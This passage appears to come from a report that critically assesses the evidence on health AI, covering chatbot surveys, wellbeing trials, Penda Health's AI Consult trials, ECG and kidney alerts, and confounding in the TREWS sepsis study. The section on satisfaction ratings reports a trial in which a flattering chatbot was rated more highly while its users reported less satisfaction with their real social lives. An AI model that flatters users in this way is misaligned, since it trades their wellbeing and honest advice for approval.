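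Ten of the study's 11 authors work for Ada or CUF. The German government funded the study with European Union money, and an Ada employee did the statistical analysis, which a CUF team then checked. Ada had no part in the Berlin trial. These ties are a reason to read Cotte and colleagues' interpretation carefully, but the lack of a control group, which they acknowledge, would be just as serious in an independent study.

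### Asking users what they would have done

Some surveys rely on users to judge what they would have done without AI. In a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, described in HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026), a quarter had recently used AI for health information. Respondents were asked whether there was a time when, because of AI's information or advice, "you did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Gallup reports that 14% of recent users said yes, and projects this to 14 million adults. It is unclear how Gallup reached this figure, since a quarter of US adults is about 67 million people, and 14% of them would be about nine million. According to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, 22% of users believed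 AI had helped them identify a concern sooner.

A "yes" to the question about skipped visits reflects an effect of AI only if the person would have gone without it. People know that they stayed away after using AI, but they have to guess what they would have done otherwise, and their guess may be poor when several things kept them away. In the same survey, 27% of recent users said they had turned to AI partly because they did not want to pay for a visit, and 14% partly because they could not. Someone who could not pay for a visit may still remember the chatbot as the reason for not going.

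The guess also depends on what the user would have done without the chatbot. Swenson and Sanders (*Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, 2026) interviewed an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth taking time off for. Without them she might see a doctor, search the web or ignore the problem, and the chatbot would have kept her from a visit only in the first case.

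Most of the "yes" answers in a survey can be wrong even if few users guess wrongly. Suppose AI's advice led 5% of users to skip a visit, and all of them say so. If one in ten of the other 95% wrongly believes the same, another 9.5% of users say yes. In total, 14.5% say yes, and about two-thirds of them are mistaken.

Even perfectly accurate answers to this question would not give the net effect on visits. If 14 in 100 users skip a visit because of the advice and 10 make one they would not have made, the net effect is four fewer visits. A randomized trial could measure that net effect, but not the size of each group. Surveys can provide rough estimates for each group, which is a good reason to ask about both. Whether a skipped visit is good or bad depends on what was wrong with the person.

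Other polls cover behaviour that people can remember. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* describes a poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. Among those who had used AI for advice about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a clinician, compared with 58% for mental health, according to Medical Economics (2026). These answers are probably more reliable than guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but they show less about cause, because many questions don't need a clinician. Most people still consult professionals. Swenson and Sanders report that about 80% of adults in the KFF poll had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about 30% from AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, about 85% said they get health information from providers at least sometimes, and about 20% from chatbots.

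### Weeks of conversation and personal advice

Researchers have run several randomized trials on chatbots and wellbeing, which a questionnaire can measure within weeks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one by a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the team asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, but did not check what they had done. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed it. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that part of the first figure reflects a general willingness to say so.

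The team combined ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, the change from the starting score was 0.09 lower among people who had discussed a problem than in the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than people who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

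In this trial, advice about a problem did no more for wellbeing than a chat about hobbies. Everyone had a chat, so the trial cannot show how either kind compares with none. The control group was still very useful for judging harm, because roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety during those weeks. Without that comparison, the chatbot's advice would have seemed to harm the mental health of more than a hundred people. The trial filtered out potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, so it is weaker evidence about unfiltered chatbots or people already in crisis.

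A single conversation may be too little to change wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model so that some people got a warm chatbot that tried to form a relationship and others got a cold, formal one. Immediately after a conversation, people's mood was about 2.5 percentage points higher on the mood scale with the warm versions, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a substantial average difference unlikely.

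Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to talk about either personal matters or UK politics. The personal group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. The political conversations may have done some good, so this difference does not show that the personal ones did harm. The only people who had no daily chats were in a separate study, and the team did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

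*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers gave a random half of 486 US students an app called Flourish, which combines a chatbot with wellbeing exercises, and put the rest on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and holds shares.

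The choice of comparator probably explains some of the difference between these trials. Students knew whether they had the app or were on the waiting list, so expectation alone could have raised the app group's ratings. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the students' comments, many of which described improved wellbeing. But students who felt better only because they expected to would have written the same comments.

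A randomized trial can also include comparisons that aren't randomized. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some of them, chosen at random, the chatbot drew on earlier conversations or a personal questionnaire. They found that several changes, including in how close people felt to the chatbot, came more from repeated use than from this personalisation. But only the personalisation was randomized. Everyone had all five conversations, so the effect of repeated use is a before-and-after comparison like the one in Portugal.

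*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers over ten days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by themselves in an online journal. The chatbot group ended up less committed to their career plans. A journal is a realistic alternative, so this is a fair test of what the chatbot adds. But it is hard to tell whether the chatbot helped or harmed people, because losing commitment to a bad plan is a benefit and it would take years to find out which plans were bad.

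### Satisfaction at the end of a chat

Companies often ask users to rate a conversation as it ends, but users can give the worse system higher ratings. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Users of the flattering version found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and said they were more likely to act on the advice. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

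That difference is small, and it comes from a measure the team had planned only as exploratory. It also compares one chatbot with another, so it does not show that the flattering one was worse than no chatbot. But a developer who had only the ratings would have picked the flattering version. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best than to say that its advice was the most useful.

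Ratings can also make personal advice look worse than it is. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people felt worse after talking about a problem than after talking about a hobby, but the difference disappeared within three weeks. A survey only at the end of the chat would have missed that recovery. Novelty also affects early ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth.

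The main problem with user ratings of medical advice is that people give them before they know whether the advice was right. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult each of two chatbots, and 50 in each group are having a heart attack. The first chatbot tells everyone it is probably heartburn, which misses all 50 heart attacks, but 900 people are satisfied. The second sends 300 people to hospital, including 45 of the 50 having a heart attack, but only 750 are satisfied because many of the others resent the unnecessary trip.

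### Care use and physical health

There is little evidence that patient-facing chatbots change care or health. None of the studies above randomly assigned people with symptoms at home to use a chatbot or not and then counted their visits, admissions or deaths. The two that involved medical care both tested Ada, which in the Berlin trial used a coded library of diseases and symptoms instead of a language model. The conversation trials measured wellbeing by questionnaire, and several used models that companies have since replaced.

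For common outcomes, such a trial might need only a few thousand people in each group. In Portugal, 21% of the people with a known outcome used emergency care. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%, and more than 16,000 people completed the symptom assessment there. CUF could have shown the booking links to everyone and Ada's report to a random half, which would also have separated the effect of the advice from that of easy booking. A health service that will not randomize can sometimes use differences in when a tool was introduced in each area, as in the evaluation of NHS 111 Online, an English triage website. Delayed treatment for heart attacks is much rarer than emergency visits, so measuring it would take far more people, and records from every hospital that might treat them.

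## Randomized trials of decision support for clinicians

Software for clinicians is easier to test than an app on a patient's phone because a clinic can switch it on for half of its staff, and the records needed to compare the patients are already in one system. Researchers have run several randomized trials that counted deaths or failed treatments, but most of the AI devices that regulators have cleared have never been tested in such a trial.

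The most fully evaluated example is AI Consult, which Penda Health built for its 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Evaluations have drawn on users' stories, a staff survey, expert audits, harm reports and two randomized comparisons, and their results differ a good deal.

Most patients at Penda see clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and displays the reply. In the first version, launched in February 2024, officers had to press a button to ask for advice. The second version, launched in January 2025, checks the notes automatically each time an officer finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can choose to open, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. Officers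 have to acknowledge the pop-up, but they can still ignore the advice.

### Praise from the officers

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose she took for a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started him on medicines. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

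This is better evidence than most testimonials because the alert came between Njeri's first diagnosis and the examination that overturned it, and a specialist confirmed what she heard. She could still be wrong about Y(0), the outcome without the alert, since she might have listened to his chest anyway, or a colleague might have found the defect at his next visit. One story also can't show how many healthy babies went to a specialist because of similar alerts. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time.

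The survey results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) were even more favorable. All 36 respondents who had AI Consult said it improved the care they gave, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But 21 of the 57 officers who had the tool did not answer, and if none of them saw an improvement, the share falls from 100% to 63%. Penda had also spent weeks coaching these officers and showing them how they ranked against colleagues at acting on alerts, which may have influenced their answers even though the survey was anonymous. And like the software developers in METR's trial, they had to guess how they would have done without AI.

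Ratings of individual replies look no more reliable. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), officers gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the replies they rated between February and October 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records covering part of the same period. The panel found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), though it considered 78 of those cases minor. Officers rated only 31% of replies, and perhaps they skipped the bad ones. But they also wouldn't mark down harmful advice they didn't recognize, and in 67 of the 115 cases the advice ended up at least partly in the final notes.

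Experts disagreed about how often the advice was harmful. Penda's staff had audited 100 early replies and found none harmful among the 99 they could assess. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about three in 10,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. One member of the physician panel was responsible for 10 of the 37 cases classed as major.

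The panel also found 118 records in which the advice had reduced or removed a risk in the officer's original notes. That is more than the 67 in which harmful advice got through, but a wrong dose of cough syrup and a missed case of meningitis both count equally in these totals. Without a control group, the study also cannot show how many of the 118 risks officers would have caught on a second look.

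### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the second version to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped with the analysis. The headline total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's table adds up to 39,579. Someone seems to have swapped two digits, because the table lists 20,589 visits in the AI group, while OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859.

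A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. In the main period, from 1 March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits where the officer lacked the tool. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of those whose officers lacked the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose officers had it. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). So most patients whose treatment the panel judged faulty felt better within eight days. Many probably had colds or other complaints that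 clear up without treatment, and some of the errors were omissions, such as failing to explain when to come back.

The phone calls are weak evidence in either direction. Only about 39% of patients answered. Penda would have needed about 24,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%, and it had fewer than 8,000. Patients' own reports can also make poor treatment look good. Patients who received drugs that the physicians considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate drugs (7.9% vs. 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

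The fall in errors is more convincing, but physicians could count only the errors they saw in the notes. An officer who listens to a patient's lungs but doesn't write it down looks careless. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Treatment errors fell by 13% when physicians rated the notes and by 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may favor notes that another language model has already checked.

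The 13% reduction in treatment errors also includes the effect of a campaign that only officers with AI Consult received. In the first month, when these officers had training but no coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the confidence interval included no change. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached officers individually and sent them their rankings.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the control group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the advice had caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer did not have the tool. Penda was running it silently in that group for comparison, and it generated several red alerts that nobody saw. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The tool recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout,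 when pop-ups did not always appear. Both cases suggest how alerts might save a life, but 12 reports from nearly 40,000 visits are too few to show which group was safer.

In March 2026, after the safety review had appeared alongside OpenAI's good news, Okumu warned of "premature celebration" in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026). Okumu is a surgeon in Nairobi who had no part in the trial then awaiting publication.

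### The 2026 trial

That trial began four days after the earlier comparison ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. This was a cluster-randomized trial, with each officer's patients forming a cluster. Randomizing individual patients would have made the two groups harder to compare, because officers could have applied what they learned from the alerts to patients they treated without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in the study.

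The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Callers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

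Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The table shows the team's estimates, adjusted for clinic and officer. An odds ratio compares the odds, p/(1 − p), in the two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) | The tool helps if the ratio is |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) | below 1 |
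| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) | below 1 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) | above 1 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) | above 1 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) | above 1 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 (0.70–1.49) | above 1 |

The clearest finding is that the notes were better. If 70% of the notes had an appropriate diagnosis without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80% had one with it, not that appropriate diagnoses rose by 74%. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the six family physicians on the panel, who rated 2,000 visits, did not know whether the officer had used AI.

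Those process measures depend on what officers wrote, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions straight into their notes. Measures of what they did changed much less. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. There was no detectable difference in diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure or in referrals of malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real differences. The exception was spending on antibiotics, which fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents that GPT-4o cost. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper drugs, though they had not planned this analysis.

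The tool certainly changed the decisions officers recorded, but its effect on care is less clear. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the replies as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was justified only 28% of the time.

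The median patient satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, among 826 people interviewed. In the earlier study by Obong'o and colleagues, one clinician had credited the first version with a noticeable rise in patients' ratings of the clinics.

### Why the raw rates and the ratio disagree

The odds ratio is about 1.08 without adjustment, slightly against AI Consult, and 0.77 with adjustment, in its favor. Adjustment can reverse the direction of a result when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics whose patients differ. The following figures are invented.

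| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at a clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures at a clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |
| Failures at both | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is slightly higher with the tool because three-quarters of the tool's patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. This is Simpson's paradox, and the fair comparison is within each clinic.

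The real groups were at least as uneven at some clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. The team seems to have randomized officers across the whole network without balancing the groups at each clinic. Penda had avoided most of this problem in the earlier study by dividing the officers at each clinic between the groups.

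Adjusting was the right decision, and the team did so in the main analysis. But the estimate changed direction when the model was applied, so it deserves some caution because it relies on the model being about right. There were only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds. Their model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the clinics would tend to agree even if chance had produced that average. Adding patients' ages, diagnoses and other details moved the ratio to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03), an interval that still includes no effect.

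With failures this rare, missing patients could also affect the result. The team lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. It also left out 306 patients whom officers from both groups had seen, although it describes the analysis as intention-to-treat. Patients who see more than one officer may well have more complicated cases.

Eight more treatments failed with AI Consult than without it, but a reader of Michigan Public's story would suppose that fewer did. The story reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant because failures were rare. The 23% comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, whose interval runs from a 45% decrease in the odds to an 8% increase. Attributing the lack of significance to the rarity of failures also implies that the decrease was real and the trial was too small to confirm it, which nobody knows. The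 University of Birmingham's press release gave only the raw failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Readers of the story would think that the tool probably helped a little, while readers of the press release might think it did slight harm.

### How many patients it would take

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

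n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | Allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

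The last column is larger because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. An officer who often misses pneumonia will have several failures, and the fifth tells investigators less than the first. The number needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (no more similar than those of any other patients) to 1 (identical). Agweyu and colleagues planned for 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006. Even this small similarity increases the required size of the trial by 50%. Recruiting more patients from the same officers is an inefficient way to compensate. At 180 patients per officer, the design effect would rise to 2, so doubling the number of patients would yield only 50% more information.

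The team designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. That was a large effect to expect from advice that officers could ignore, in clinics where most patients recover anyway. If the tool cuts failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting the reduction.

Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8% would take a similar total, 146,000, before adjusting for clustering. But the paper links its own estimate, of more than 100,000, to hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer. By the formula, about 140,000 patients would be enough to detect a fall in admissions and deaths from 0.365%, the rate without the tool, to 0.28%, again before adjusting for clustering. A trial of about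 32,000 could detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, even after adjusting for clustering. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so this smaller trial would be feasible if enough patients agreed to take part and more officers joined.

Contamination, in which people in the comparison group get some of the benefit of the treatment, makes an effect harder to find. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk about cases, and a software error briefly gave some comparison officers access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits. In the 2025 survey, one officer had mentioned that colleagues without the tool were also writing better notes.

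Earlier use of the tool may have mattered more. Officers had used the first version in 47% of visits by September 2024, and half of them had just spent 11 weeks with the second. Korom and colleagues found that during those weeks the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts. Many of them probably took those habits into the trial's comparison group. If this lowered the comparison group's failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, and the rate with the tool was 1.5%, each group would need about 28,000 patients instead of 10,800, even before accounting for clustering. The trial would also be measuring the benefit of keeping the tool rather than of introducing it.

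### What the null result rules out

The trial did not find a statistically significant effect, and it cannot distinguish between a useful improvement, no effect and slight harm. If 2.0% of treatments fail without AI Consult, the confidence interval includes failure rates from about 1.1% to 2.2% with it. A large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, and so is a cut of more than about half.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Over Penda's 400,000 annual visits, five per 1,000 would be 2,000 fewer failures a year for about $16,000 in language model fees, or $8 for each failure avoided. Even a much smaller effect would be worth having at that price. The trial therefore gives little reason to abandon such a cheap tool, even though it does not establish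 that the tool makes patients healthier.

The trial is also weak evidence about rare harms. The paper calls the tool safe in its summary but cautions in its discussion that the result does not prove equal safety. The team recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths and judged that the tool had caused none of them. If that judgment is right, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/4,693, or about one serious harm per 1,560 patients. At Penda's volume, that could still mean more than 250 people harmed a year. The judgment might also be wrong, because reviewers would have trouble recognizing a death that followed from false reassurance. Directly comparing admissions and deaths does not require tracing their causes, but the interval runs from a 70% cut in the odds to almost a doubling.

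Two weeks is too short for some benefits to appear. If the boy with the heart defect had gone home with a diagnosis of a cold, and the cold had cleared up, the trial would have counted him as a success, because the callers would have had no event to report and the physicians nothing to judge. A tool that finds silent conditions such as anemia, high blood pressure or a heart murmur could benefit patients over several years without changing the two-week outcome.

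The result is also specific to Penda's clinics in mid-2025. These clinics already audited their officers and gave them regular feedback, so there may have been less to improve than in a rural public clinic. Models released since then are far more capable than GPT-4o and may give better advice. But treatment failure would be no more common with a better model, so a trial would need just as many patients to detect the same difference.

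### Trials in sicker patients

Outcomes are easier to measure where more patients are in danger. The clearest success so far is a 2024 trial in Taiwan of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and estimates the patient's risk of death. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, researchers randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 physicians to an alert group or to usual care. In the alert group, the physician received the software's report and a warning if the patient was at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the usual-care group.

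That is about one death avoided for every 143 patients. By a simple calculation, the difference has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller. The reduction was mainly among patients the software classed as high-risk. Their death rate over the period was 31% lower with the alerts (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). If the warnings caused the benefit, it should appear in this group, since physicians got no warning about anyone else.

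The trial also found a reduction in cardiac deaths that seems implausibly large. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review of trials in heart disease, reports that 0.2% of high-risk patients died of cardiac causes with the alerts and 2.4% without them. A warning that doctors may ignore is unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten cardiac deaths. Because the percentages are so small, a few more or fewer deaths, or a few uncertain causes of death, would change the ratio a lot. Several of the researchers also declared a financial interest in the software. Deaths from any cause are a more reliable measure because nobody has to decide what the patient died of.

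The alert had some advantages over AI Consult. It gave physicians information they could not easily get from the recording themselves, and the patients were already in hospital, where physicians could monitor or treat them that day. Deaths were also about 70 times as common. Of the comparison patients, 4.3% died within 90 days, compared with roughly 0.06% of everyone in the Kenyan trial, which followed patients for only two weeks.

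The same review of heart trials describes another Taiwanese study, of 43,234 patients, in which AI read electrocardiograms for signs of a blocked artery. Among heart-attack patients in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure that opens the artery was 82 minutes with the AI alerts and 96 without them (p = 0.002). Time to treatment is still a process measure, but it is much closer to the outcome than the quality of a note is, because heart muscle dies while the artery is blocked. There is less evidence that language models help in hospital medicine. The review of internal medicine includes one trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid, in which 50 physicians worked through standardized cases. The trial involved no patients, so it could not measure patient outcomes. The physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it.

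Alerts can also fail to improve outcomes, and may even worsen them. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of a simple alert at six American hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that software can detect from a rise in blood creatinine. According to the trial's data page, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), the record system assigned each of the 6,030 patients to an alert or to usual care. An NHS summary reports that within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or suffered further kidney damage, compared with 20.9% in the usual-care group (relative risk 1.02, 0.93 to 1.13).

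At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, against 8.6% of those without, according to Physician's Weekly. Seven extra deaths per 100 patients would be a very serious harm if the alerts caused them. But researchers who divide a trial into many subgroups will sometimes find a large difference by chance, and the alerts' known effects on care were slight. Doctors ordered a few more urine and creatinine tests and recorded the kidney injury more often. It is hard to see how those changes could cause so many deaths, but the death rate nearly doubled, so the result can't easily be dismissed. If the trial had measured only tests and record-keeping, the alerts would have looked like a small success.

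Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse where hospitals used alerts, but more patients had dialysis. That could mean doctors were treating kidney failure sooner, or that they were giving dialysis to people who would have recovered without it.

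Kidney alerts looked less effective in randomized trials than in studies without randomization. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, the report of a later kidney-alert trial, counts ten earlier studies without randomization, seven of which found better outcomes such as fewer deaths or shorter hospital stays. Three randomized trials were less encouraging, and in two of them some group of patients did worse with the alerts. The best-known results for sepsis alerts also come from a study without randomization. A hospital that introduces an alert may retrain its staff and improve its records in the same year, and a before-and-after comparison will include the effects of those changes in its estimate of the alert's effect.

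## Comparing people who followed the advice with people who did not

The best-known result for a sepsis alert comes from comparing patients whose clinicians responded to it quickly with patients whose clinicians did not. Sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, can kill within days. Hospitals and app companies often make this kind of comparison because it needs no separate control group. The software already records who acted on its advice, and everyone else becomes the comparison group. But people choose whether to act on advice, and their reasons may also affect the outcome.

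Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis alert that has no effect on anyone. It goes off for 200 patients with sepsis. The signs are clear in 100 of them, and 10% of these patients die. The signs are unclear in the other 100, and 30% die. Clinicians respond quickly to 80% of the clear cases, mostly because they already suspected sepsis, but to only 20% of the unclear ones.

| | Died after a quick response | Died after a slow response |
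|---|---|---|
| Clear sepsis | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Unclear sepsis | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All patients | 14 of 100 (14%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Quick responses seem to cut deaths almost in half, although response speed makes no difference to any patient. Of the 200 patients, 40 die, as many as would have died without the alert. This is confounding by severity, because the type of sepsis affects both the response and the risk of death. The bias can also run the other way if clinicians hurry to the patients who look sickest, which can make a useful alert appear to increase deaths.

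An analyst who knows which cases were clear can correct the error by comparing patients within each row of the table. To get a single figure for each kind of response, the analyst averages the two rows, weighting each by its share of all the patients. That gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20% for both quick and slow responses, so the difference disappears. But real records seldom include how clear the case looked to the doctor.

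### The TREWS study

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts clinicians, who can confirm that they also suspect it. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of patients' outcomes at five hospitals. The study covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, but the main comparison used the 6,877 patients who had sepsis and whose alert came before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients and did not do so for the other 2,657.

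*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with quick confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply adjusted death rates of roughly 14.5% and 18%. The adjustment covered patients' age and other demographic details, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and measures of severity.

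All 6,877 patients had an alert, so even a perfect adjustment would estimate the effect of confirming an alert quickly, not the effect of having one. A doctor who is about to order antibiotics anyway may confirm the alert first, and the software then gets credit for the antibiotics.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (2022) that confounding had probably biased the result severely. To show how, they took emergency department records from two other health systems and simulated an alert at a random time after each patient arrived. They put 60% of the patients who already had a blood lactate result above 1 mmol/L into a "study arm" and everyone else into a "control arm". Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis.

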